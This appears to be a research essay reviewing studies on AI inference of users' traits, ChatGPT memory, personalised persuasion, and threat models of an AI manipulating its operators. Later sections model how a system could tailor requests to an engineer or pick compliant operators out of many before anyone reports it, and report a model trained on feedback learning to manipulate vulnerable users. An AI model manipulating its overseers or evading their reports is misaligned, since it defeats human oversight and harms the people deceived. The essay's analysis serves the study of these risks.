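*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to detect minors from their conversations with a chatbot, using 8,328 synthetic Chinese dialogues. Much of the difficulty is working out whom a clue is about. A message about homework may come from a pupil, a parent or an adult remembering school. Adults studying for professional exams also use much of the same vocabulary as teenagers. The method therefore makes the model quote the words behind each conclusion and link them to the current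 speaker. This raised F1 for minors by 6.4 points compared with asking the same kind of model directly. Half of the test dialogues were by minors, so precision would be lower on a service with few minors.

When the evidence was insufficient, this method answered "adult", the opposite of OpenAI's default. Zhang and colleagues point out that in those cases the answer means only that the dialogue doesn't support calling the speaker a minor. A record of a system's conclusions about its users can easily hide that distinction.

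Models can still misjudge a user's age when they hear the user's voice. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested three models on recordings of children under 13. The models judged the children to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. Every model sometimes judged the same recording to be of someone under 13 in one response and over 18 in another.

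Anthropic doesn't offer Claude to minors. It announced in December 2025 that it would flag users suspected of being under 18 and deactivate their accounts, according to Gizmodo. Claude can also check a user's age during a chat, based on what they said earlier. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that rates technology for families, found that these checks were inconsistent and that users could avoid them by starting a new chat.

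### What ChatGPT wrote down

ChatGPT's memory feature stores short statements from one conversation for use in later ones. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, ACM Web Conference 2026) examined these statements in data from 80 people, mostly from Europe and the United States. The participants had used their legal right to a copy of their ChatGPT data and then donated it. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, so they don't represent casual users.

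The researchers found 2,050 memory entries belonging to 65 participants, or about 32 each. For 96% of the entries, they found no request to store anything. They looked for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that" in the user's message, so they may have missed requests worded differently. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports nearly the same figure, 95.4%, for 7,051 memory updates in another collection of donated chats. In its documentation, OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT can save useful details without being asked, but also that they control what it remembers.

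Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the entries, and it found psychological content in 52% of them. Some would be very useful to a manipulator. One entry recorded that a user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family, and another that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little money and limited access to their doctors. Another example in the paper describes a fear of failure, particularly over career decisions.

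Most of the psychological entries were probably less intimate. A "desire" appeared in 73% of them, but that category includes any preference or goal, so a favourite band would count. Emotions appeared in 14% of them, or about 7% of all entries. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) points out that the figures describe stored entries in one dataset and don't establish the claim, made in an October 2026 post on X, that the notes are a secret psychological profile of every user.

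GPT-4o also checked each entry against the user's history, and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. When one user asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, ChatGPT stored that they wanted to improve their energy levels by adjusting their diet, which counted as a logical inference. Another asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which counted as weakly supported. Some entries rated as unsupported may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o didn't have access to.

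About three quarters of the notes repeated what people had said, and the examples of inference mostly go only slightly beyond it. The share of inference may be somewhat higher, because the history that GPT-4o checked included earlier memory entries. A guess that ChatGPT stored in March could count as support for another guess in May. The paper's better-known figure, that 84% of entries are grounded in the user's own text, is weaker evidence. The paper defines grounding by how many of an entry's words appear somewhere in the history, and a long history contains most common words.

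The study checked the entries only against the conversations, so it can't show how many were true. For example, someone may ask for bands like Nirvana because they are buying a present.

ChatGPT also stored much less than it could have. In the same conversations, GPT-4o found personal information in 12,784 of the prompts that had produced no memory entry, or about 61%. The researchers trained models to reword prompts so that they revealed less. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" could become a question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rewritten prompts no longer tied the sensitive information to the user.

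The percentages describe an earlier version of ChatGPT's memory, because OpenAI has changed it since these people donated their data, and they cover only entries saved by a tool called "bio". They are still a useful record of which facts about a person one company's software selected to help in later conversations.

### From one message to months of them

With stored memory, the claim about operators covers more than inference from a short text. An operator may type only "Looks good, thanks", which reveals almost nothing, but the system can read it alongside everything it has kept from earlier exchanges.

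An operator who sends 20 messages a day, each as long as the 25-word chart request, writes 500 words daily. After 120 working days, or about six months, the system has received 2,400 messages totaling 60,000 words, the length of a short novel. How much of that text the system can retrieve later depends on how its provider and the operator's employer have set it up.

Much of this text will be repetitive and add little evidence. More text helps mainly because it is more likely to include a rare, revealing sentence. Suppose each message independently has a 0.1% chance of revealing something a manipulator could use, such as the user's dread of the next audit. The chance that at least one of 2,400 messages does so is 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰⁰, or about 91%.

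An AI system with memory can store a fact its operator wrote as a one-line note and use it months later, even if the original sentence is no longer in its context. This takes no unusual skill at reading people, since the operator stated the fact. An AI of ordinary ability with six months of notes may therefore have more information about an operator than a superhuman reader could infer from one message.

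Old notes can also mislead. An operator who was anxious about an audit in March may have passed it in April. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT mostly stored goals and plans. These usually last longer than moods, but people can still change them without telling the system.

### Whether the answers change

ChatGPT changes its behaviour according to a user's estimated age. Since August 2026, users whom OpenAI estimates to be under 18 have automatically received a separate version, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version may steer a pupil who asks for a quick homework answer towards working through the problem. It also restricts sexual and violent content, and OpenAI's rules forbid it from using romantic language or implying that it has feelings. OpenAI notifies adults whose accounts it moves to this version. Because OpenAI designed these changes in advance,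 they aren't evidence that a model adapts to its users on its own.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) looked for that kind of adaptation in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. They took real conversations from users who had reported their age, gender and other traits, and added a question to the end of each one. The questions included what starting salary to request, whether to see a doctor and whether a landlord's demand was legal. Three modest-sized open models answered with either a number or a yes or no.

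Where the recommended salaries differed detectably between groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342. On the other subjects, the equivalent gaps averaged between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points, or about one question in 50 at most. Individual conversations made a far bigger difference, changing salary advice by up to $20,000. The best predictor was the conversation's topic, such as job hunting or travel, which mattered more than the user's age or gender.

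The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a larger Chinese model, to infer the users' traits from a single conversation.

| Trait | Kimi K2.6 correct | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4% | 58.9% |
| Gender | 58.6% | 49.8% |
| Age | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Marital status | 58.3% | 59.3% |
| Religion | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| Ethnicity | 68.4% | 73.2% |
| Education | 33.0% | 59.7% |

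Kimi beat the simple rule on only two of the seven traits. On education, it did no better than guessing at random among the three options. The researchers appear to have switched off Kimi's step-by-step reasoning to save money, so the scores may understate what it could do.

A model's internal activity might also contain information about a trait that its answers don't reveal. To check, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict users' traits from the internal activity of two of the smaller models. In some layers the probes did better than guessing, but still poorly. English proficiency was again the easiest trait to predict. Knowing a user's proficiency might help a manipulator, because an operator who struggles with English may be less likely to notice a misleading clause in a long report.

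Traits that people state outright may affect a model's answers more than traits implied by their writing. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, in which models gave less factual answers after reading a short biography of a user with weaker English, less education or a home outside the United States. Other studies they cite found that explicitly mentioning a group changes answers differently from conversations written by members of that group. If stated traits do have a stronger effect, a stored note stating a fact about an operator could influence a model more than the messages it came from, though none of these studies tested stored notes.

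The small group differences also don't rule out other kinds of tailoring. A model could flatter one person and reassure another while giving both the same advice, and a yes-or-no answer wouldn't show the difference. Averages by age or gender would also miss a response to something personal, such as one operator's fear of failure.

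## Whether knowing a person makes them easier to persuade

An inference about a person helps a manipulator only if acting on it changes the outcome. Researchers test this by randomly assigning people to receive either a message tailored to them or an ordinary one, then comparing the effects. Most of these experiments used facts that participants had reported about themselves. The results therefore show how much an accurate profile helps, but an AI that inferred the same facts from a few lines of text would get some of them wrong.

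### Messages written for one reader

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, asked ChatGPT to write messages suited to particular psychological profiles. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 people, personalised messages influenced people more than other messages did. This held for product marketing and appeals about climate action, and for messages matched to personality, ideology or moral values. ChatGPT needed only one short prompt naming the trait to write them. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also found that political ads were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. They warn of a "manipulation machine" that infers personality from the text people consume and then writes ads to suit, with no human involved.

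Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, got a different result. GPT-4 wrote participants a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. For some people it used up to nine true facts about their background and politics, for others false facts, and for the rest it wrote the best message it could without any personal facts. The table shows how far each kind of message moved opinion, in percentage points, compared with a control group.

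| Issue | True facts | No facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, messages based on true facts about the reader were slightly less persuasive than messages based on none, though chance could explain the difference. They were clearly less persuasive on China and NATO. Each extra fact added 0.13 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest arguments may be the ones that appeal to most people. GPT-4 may also have written for a stereotype, such as the typical Democrat, and put off the many Democrats who don't fit it.

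The same experiment can make tailoring look useful or useless, depending on the comparison. On NATO, messages tailored to true facts about a person beat those tailored to false facts by 4.7 points, but the ordinary message beat both, and that is the message a manipulator who knows nothing about the person would send.

The two sides disagree less than their results suggest. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz warned against treating this result as proof that AI can't personalise effectively, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model with one way of prompting it, and they expected later experiments to find some advantage from personalisation. They had also used mostly demographic facts, while the more successful studies matched messages to psychological traits. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, a review of this research,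 proposes classifying experiments partly by the type and source of their personal data.

### Six facts about an opponent

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used live debates because a persuader who sends only one message can't respond to objections. The 900 participants each spent about ten minutes debating GPT-4 or another person on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

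| Opponent | Odds of more agreement with the opponent, compared with a human who had no facts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with six facts | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without facts | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with six facts | −16% | −42% to +23% |

An 81% increase in the odds means that GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive than a human in 64% of pairs where the two weren't equally persuasive. Only the first row differs detectably from the human baseline, and that difference could come from the opponent being GPT-4, from its having the facts, or from both. Isolating the value of the facts requires comparing GPT-4 with them to GPT-4 without them.

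The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that result in *Author Correction* in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The facts raised the odds by 49%, with a confidence interval from −3% to +128%. By the same conversion as before, GPT-4 with the facts would do better in about 60% of unequal pairs. The experiment was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 69%.

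Tailoring may also be less effective when people already hold strong opinions. GPT-4, when given facts about a person, was clearly more persuasive than humans on topics where people held weak or moderate opinions, but not where they held strong ones. The estimate for strong opinions was so imprecise, though, that the true effect could have been just as large.

### What made chatbots persuasive

The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied many features of the persuader at once.

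| Change to the persuader | Extra opinion change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | 3.5 |
| Open models choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
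| Personal data | 0.4 |

Personal data seems to help persuasion slightly, adding an estimated 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). The average condition in the study moved opinion by 9.4 points, about 20 times as much. The researchers tried several ways of using the data, including training on conversations labelled with nine facts about each person, and none added more than one point.

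The simplest of these methods is close to what the claim about operators describes. Before the conversation, participants rated their view and explained it in their own words, and the model received both. The model therefore had a short text by each person on the subject under discussion, but this added very little to its persuasiveness.

However, the models without personal data could still read everything participants typed during the conversation and adapt to it. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to an ongoing conversation. This adaptation may explain some of the larger advantage that conversation had over a fixed message, though conversations also gave the model more time and space to argue.

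A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people. The same average gain of 0.43 points could come from a gain of 21.5 points for one person in 50 and no gain for the rest. Hackenburg and Margetts found that the effect of tailoring didn't vary detectably with gender, education or party. But people who can't bear to look incompetent are found across all those groups, and in none of these experiments was a model told about someone's private fear and asked to exploit it.

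Physical signals might also be more useful than a written profile. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) tested this idea with a chatbot that adapted to heart rate and pupil size measured by a headset. It had 24 participants, far too few to detect a gain of a point or less.

### The cost of a wrong guess

In the study by Hackenburg and Margetts, messages based on false facts moved opinion by 3.1 points less than ordinary messages did. A manipulator that infers its facts therefore risks doing worse than if it had ignored them. Tailoring pays on average only if the inference is right often enough:

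accuracy needed = loss when wrong / (loss when wrong + gain when right)

If a wrong inference loses 3.08 points and a right one gains 0.43, the inference must be right about 88% of the time to break even. If the gain were a full point, more than any method in the 2025 study achieved, the inference would have to be right about 75% of the time. A language model's personality guess typically puts someone on the correct side of the average about 60% of the time.

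This calculation is rough because the estimate of the loss comes from fixed messages and the estimate of the gain from conversations. In a conversation, a model can change its approach if the person's replies show that a guess was wrong. If its confidence is well calibrated, it can also avoid most of the loss by tailoring only when its confidence is high, but it would then give up the gain for most people.

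### Persuasion without a profile

By 2026, AI could out-persuade human experts without relying on personal data. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They instructed the AI models to provide information, and their description of the experiment mentions no profile of the listener. On political issues, AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 4.6 points more than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

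AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

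Attention to the individual didn't seem to help the human persuaders either. They said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than those built on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so they may have used the personal one more often with people who were harder to persuade.

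Other experiments also suggest that facts help AI persuade people. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories fell by 11.6 points on average when the AI supplied facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade, and by only 3.8 points when it had to argue without facts. Asking it to be brief cut the number of claims by about a third but didn't detectably weaken the effect, so more facts don't always make it more persuasive. In two experiments with 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did.

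If the same facts persuade most people, a manipulator has less to gain from knowing who it is talking to. Tailoring might matter more when the AI can't write at length. In the debates by Salvi and colleagues, where the six facts may have helped, GPT-4 was limited to one or two sentences at each stage. Nobody has tested whether this limit explains the difference.

Most of the opinion change is temporary. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a median of ten months, and among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

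### Eight weeks of covert argument

An AI that people talk to every day could spread its attempts to persuade them over months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

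Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The covert chatbot needed to know only each person's existing view. It had many chances to learn more over eight weeks, but the experiment didn't compare chatbots that knew more with chatbots that knew less, so it can't show what a detailed profile would have added. The results do indicate that that much contact isn't enough by itself to change someone's mind.

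The amount of argument probably explains most of the gap. People seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy, while the open conversation was entirely about it. Being open about the intent to persuade is unlikely to have helped, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before the conversation offers some protection. An AI system seeking approval at work for something it was already working on wouldn't have to wait for the topic to come up.

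Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI agents to try to persuade Reddit users without their consent, and dropped their plan to publish the results after protests. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the agents' tactics. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the large effects in paid studies haven't appeared in the real world, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the same models. That is some evidence against a large effect, but successful covert persuasion would be hard to notice.

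### Models that learned to pick out vulnerable users

Nearly all these experiments measured persuasion by argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Knowing someone's weaknesses could matter more for manipulation, and the best-known evidence for this comes from a simulation.

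In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations, the users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down, and training made the well-rated kinds of reply more likely. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some of these users gave better ratings if the chatbot encouraged them.

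When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice, so a random sample of conversations would mostly have shown good behaviour. The model often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety training throughout had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using other models to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

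The researchers had another AI write each user's background, with instructions to imply that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The model therefore didn't need to be good at judging users' character. Real people's messages rarely contain such clear clues. The experiment shows that training can unintentionally teach a model to exploit a difference between users that it can already detect, but it doesn't measure how well a model can detect vulnerability in ordinary text.

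Part of the problem soon appeared in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably one of the causes. But the flattery was widespread, and there was no evidence that the model had singled out vulnerable people.

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues also optimised models for their effect on people, but used real reactions. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. Choosing the best-scoring replies made open models more persuasive, but letting the predictor use personal data added less than a point. Real people may have fewer exploitable differences than the simulated users, at least when the goal is to change their political opinions. The methods also differ in that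 Williams and colleagues changed the model itself, which could let it find approaches that choosing among existing replies would never produce.

### From opinions to actions

An operator can approve a payment without changing any opinion, so the results above may not apply. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and actions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. After conversations averaging seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

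An approach's effect on opinions was almost unrelated to its effect on signatures, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. Arguing from facts worked well on opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. The most effective, at 23.7 points, let the model choose among all the techniques as the conversation went on. That allows some adaptation to the person, but the next-best strategy was only 2.5 points behind.

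The small benefit of personal data for changing opinions is therefore weak evidence about its benefit for getting people to act, which could be larger. None of the large experiments measured whether people acted. Hackenburg and colleagues list personalised messaging among the things researchers need to retest with behaviour as the outcome.

The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but produced signatures mainly among those who did. The most useful thing to know about someone may therefore be whether they already lean towards the action. An AI system could often learn that by asking, without inferring anything about their personality.

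These actions required very little of people. In the 2026 comparison with professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The researchers offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later and found no remaining effect of either.

People may be harder to influence when more money is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another person, but neither changed how much people gave. The AI's role may also explain the difference, since it was giving advice here but trying to raise money in the £1 experiment.

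A person's knowledge of the AI can also affect how easily it persuades them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants argued for wrong answers to questions that participants had answered with an average confidence of 95%. Participants agreed with the assistants 42% of the time in conversation and 17% of the time when given a fixed hint. When an assistant had been helpful earlier and participants had received feedback showing this, they agreed with it in 67% of conversations. Without that feedback, earlier helpfulness made no detectable difference.

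## What manipulation threat models assume about operators

Accounts of how an AI might manipulate an operator differ a lot in how well the AI would have to know the operator. The best-known account doesn't start from anything the operator has written.

### Sealed boxes and safety thresholds

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued with people who wanted to keep a dangerous AI on a sealed computer with a single text channel to its programmers. He said a mind much faster and better than a human one would talk its way out: "It would make you want to let it out." To test doubters, he played the AI in a private chat while the doubter played a gatekeeper who could release it. He did this twice that year, staking $10 and then $20, and both gatekeepers let him out.

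Under the rules he wrote down afterwards, the gatekeeper must keep talking for at least two hours and decide without consulting anyone, which helps the AI. But the AI wins only if the gatekeeper releases it knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking someone into typing the wrong words doesn't count. Most operators are in nearly the opposite position, since they can close the window whenever they like but could approve something they have misunderstood.

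Two hours of conversation would tell an AI far more than a few lines could. In Yudkowsky's argument, the AI could use either what it learned about the gatekeeper or an argument that works on most people. The two tests don't show which it would use, because he has kept the conversations secret, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He also tested only people who favoured boxing an AI and couldn't imagine being persuaded to release it. People with that much interest in AI may be unusually willing to follow a strange argument to its end.

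Google DeepMind worries more about people using AI to manipulate the public. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules. In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings over the course of interactions, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and advises against very costly security for such models, partly because the harm would build up slowly and society could defend itself. The definition doesn't require the model to know whom it is talking to.

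Another threshold in the framework is more relevant to operators. It covers models that can discover and use details of the setting they run in, and evade basic oversight, well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. Those details could include an operator's habits, but Google doesn't mention them.

The company's researchers have also tested manipulation on people, in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Some participants discussed a question of policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. The researchers gave the model a covert goal and instructed it either to use particular manipulative tactics or to avoid deceiving anyone. Other participants read one-sided information cards. All participants could then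 act on their final view, including with money.

The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict its success, and the results varied between subjects and countries. The researchers varied the model's instructions but didn't compare models that knew more about the participant with models that knew less, so the experiments can't show how much the model's inferences about the participant added to its influence.

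### Whether people are easy to manipulate

The truesight literature depends most heavily on inference, and *Truesight* applies it directly to the sealed box. Word choice, syntax and typing errors in even a carefully cleaned question may reveal more than its writer intends, and over a long interaction the model may learn things nobody meant to tell it. The proposal concludes that "the box leaks". It also assumes that a model would have to work out who is asking, and why, before it could behave well only when tested.

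A leak can be real and still too small to matter, and *Truesight* has no measurements of its own.

Several critics doubt that people are so easy to influence. Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, call current concerns about AI and voting "overblown in light of the available evidence". Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* accepts that AI can persuade but argues that deeply held political beliefs remain hard to change. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) adds that most people will continue to see little political news, so AI will mostly reinforce what they already do.

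If these critics are right about elections, a campaign that knew every voter's personality would still struggle to persuade them. Their reasons apply less well to operators, who have to read what the system writes to do their job, whereas voters can ignore political messages for months. Operators also make decisions about which few people have deeply held beliefs, such as whether to extend a software licence.

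*Risks from AI persuasion* takes the threat seriously but accepts an evolutionary argument against it, that there shouldn't be easy ways for an untrusted party to manipulate a human. People whom any stranger could control would presumably have done badly, so their descendants would be rare today. This argument applies only to untrusted parties, and operators may come to trust a system that has been right for six months. In one experiment, people agreed with an assistant's wrong answers much more often after seeing that it had helped them earlier.

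*Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* is also sceptical that a misaligned AI could follow this path reliably, and suggests that people trying to reduce AI risk could find more useful defences to work on. It still calls for more research on long-term influence and dependence on AI companions, a reasonable exception because most persuasion experiments last minutes.

### Two hundred words from one operator

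To manipulate an operator by reading them, an AI system has to infer something about them, choose an approach that fits that inference, use the approach without being noticed and get the result it wants. Multiplying the chances of these four steps together can understate the threat, because an operator may say yes even if the system has misread them.

Suppose an engineer supervises an AI system that runs experiments on rented computers. She sends it a 200-word message explaining that last week's run went over budget, listing the results she needs by Thursday and asking for a cheaper plan. The message ends, "I've gone back to Dana for more money twice and I'm not doing it again." The system's goal is to get her to approve a longer run than the work needs.

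If the model has no other information about her, it can still identify her job, her deadline and her reluctance to ask Dana, because she stated them. It has to guess whether she is generally anxious about authority or just tired of Dana. Personality guesses from essays more than three times as long were right about 61% of the time at best, so 60% accuracy is a generous estimate for a work message.

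If she is a familiar author, the model may recognise her. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right account for 69% of comments of at least 200 words by the most active Reddit users, though applying that figure to a work message is again generous. If we assume the model judges her character as well as GPT-4 judged public figures when it has the right name, about 80% of its guesses would fall on the correct side of the average. If we also assume it does no better than chance when it has the wrong name, its guess about her would be right about 71% of the time overall.

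The remaining numbers are all assumed. A generic request gets her approval 20% of the time and makes her suspicious 5% of the time. A request that fits her gets approval 25% of the time and raises no more suspicion than the generic one. One that doesn't fit gets approval 10% of the time and makes her suspicious 15% of the time, because reassurance sounds odd to someone who wasn't worried.

| What the system relies on | Guess about her is right | She approves | She becomes suspicious |
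|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request, no guess | – | 20% | 5% |
| Her 200 words, as a stranger | 60% | 19% | 9% |
| Her 200 words, as a familiar author | 71% | 21% | 8% |
| Her name from the login, and her public record | 80% | 22% | 7% |
| A guess that is always right | 100% | 25% | 5% |

The system would do slightly better to ignore its guess about an operator it doesn't recognise, because tailoring a request increases approvals only if the guess is right more than 67% of the time. Recognising the operator raises its accuracy just above 67%, but also creates more suspicion. The system could do a little better by sending the ordinary request whenever it was unsure.

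The results depend on how much a correct guess is assumed to help. If a fitting request got approval 60% of the time instead of 25%, reading the stranger's 200 words would double the system's chances, from 20% to 40%, even though it was wrong about her just as often. Experiments on opinions found that personal data added less than a percentage point, but none tried to exploit a private fear. The disagreement over whether to fear a superhuman reader is therefore partly about how much an accurate guess helps, which better tests of inference won't settle.

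A public record can also contain facts more useful than a correct guess about a trait such as neuroticism. For example, if the engineer once blogged about taking the blame for an overspend at a previous company, a model that recognised her might recall the post.

Wrong guesses are riskier for the system when it has to keep working with the same person. If each attempt is independent, ten ordinary requests have a 40% chance of making her suspicious at least once, compared with 61% for ten requests based on guesses about a stranger. Once suspicious, she can reread the earlier messages or show them to a colleague, so one bad guess may expose attempts that had worked.

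### More text, and questions

Defenders of these threat models can reply that real operators write more than 200 words. A system with stored memory may have months of notes, including fears the operator stated outright. The weak results on short texts therefore don't show that operators are safe, but remembering a stated fear doesn't require a superhuman ability to infer things from text.

The system can also ask questions and adjust to the answers, and Yudkowsky's two-hour minimum would give it time to do so. GPT-4 guessed people's personalities correctly about 65% of the time when it had a hidden instruction to work out what they were like. In the engineer's case, that accuracy would make a tailored request almost as effective as an ordinary one.

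Adjusting to an operator's replies may matter more than asking questions. If a system tries reassurance, gets a curt answer and switches to plain figures, it has found a better approach without learning why the first one failed. The operator's reply is direct evidence about the request, while a personality trait only suggests how they might react. But the system gets that evidence only after making a mistake that the operator has also seen.

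### Choosing among many operators

A system that works with hundreds of people doesn't need to persuade any particular person. Williams and colleagues showed in simulation that training can teach a model to treat a vulnerable 2% of users differently, and the effect showed little sign of weakening as the vulnerable group shrank. The result held even when the researchers stopped telling the model that those users were gullible, so the model could tell the two groups apart by other differences.

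How much reading helps with this choice depends on what happens when someone refuses. Suppose, as before, that 20 of 1,000 operators would bend a rule for a plausible reason. Suppose also that some of those who refuse report the request, and that the first report puts an end to the attempts. If the system approaches people in random order, the chance that it succeeds before anyone reports it is:

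chance of success first = A / (A + R)

A is the number of people in the chosen group who would agree, and R is the number who would report the request. The calculation leaves out people who refuse and say nothing, because they neither help nor stop the system. The table uses two assumed reporting rates among people who refuse, 10% and 50%.

| How accurately the system sorts operators | Success first, if 10% of refusers report | Success first, if 50% report |
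|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 17% | 4% |
| 54.6% | 20% | 5% |
| 80% | 45% | 14% |
| 95% | 79% | 44% |

Reading a person's text has a larger effect here than it did in the engineer's case. At 80% accuracy, most of the people the system picks would still refuse, but its chance of succeeding before anyone reports it rises from 17% to 45%. This is the strongest argument for the view that even imperfect inference is dangerous, because the system can wait for someone who looks promising and leave everyone else alone.

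The table also shows that reading people adds almost nothing to the system's chances at 54.6% accuracy, the average for recent language models at judging lies. Nobody has measured how well a model can pick out people who would bend a rule. More reporting also lowers the system's chances in every row. If nobody ever reported a request, the system would eventually succeed without reading anyone. An employer can encourage reporting without knowing how well the system reads people.

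### Blind spots that everyone shares

A manipulator may not need a personal profile. Large experiments found that dense factual argument moves opinions more than personal data does. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* contrasts this result with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's warning about "superhuman persuasion". The finding gives people less reason to fear personal profiles, but an AI that can persuade without them is a further concern.

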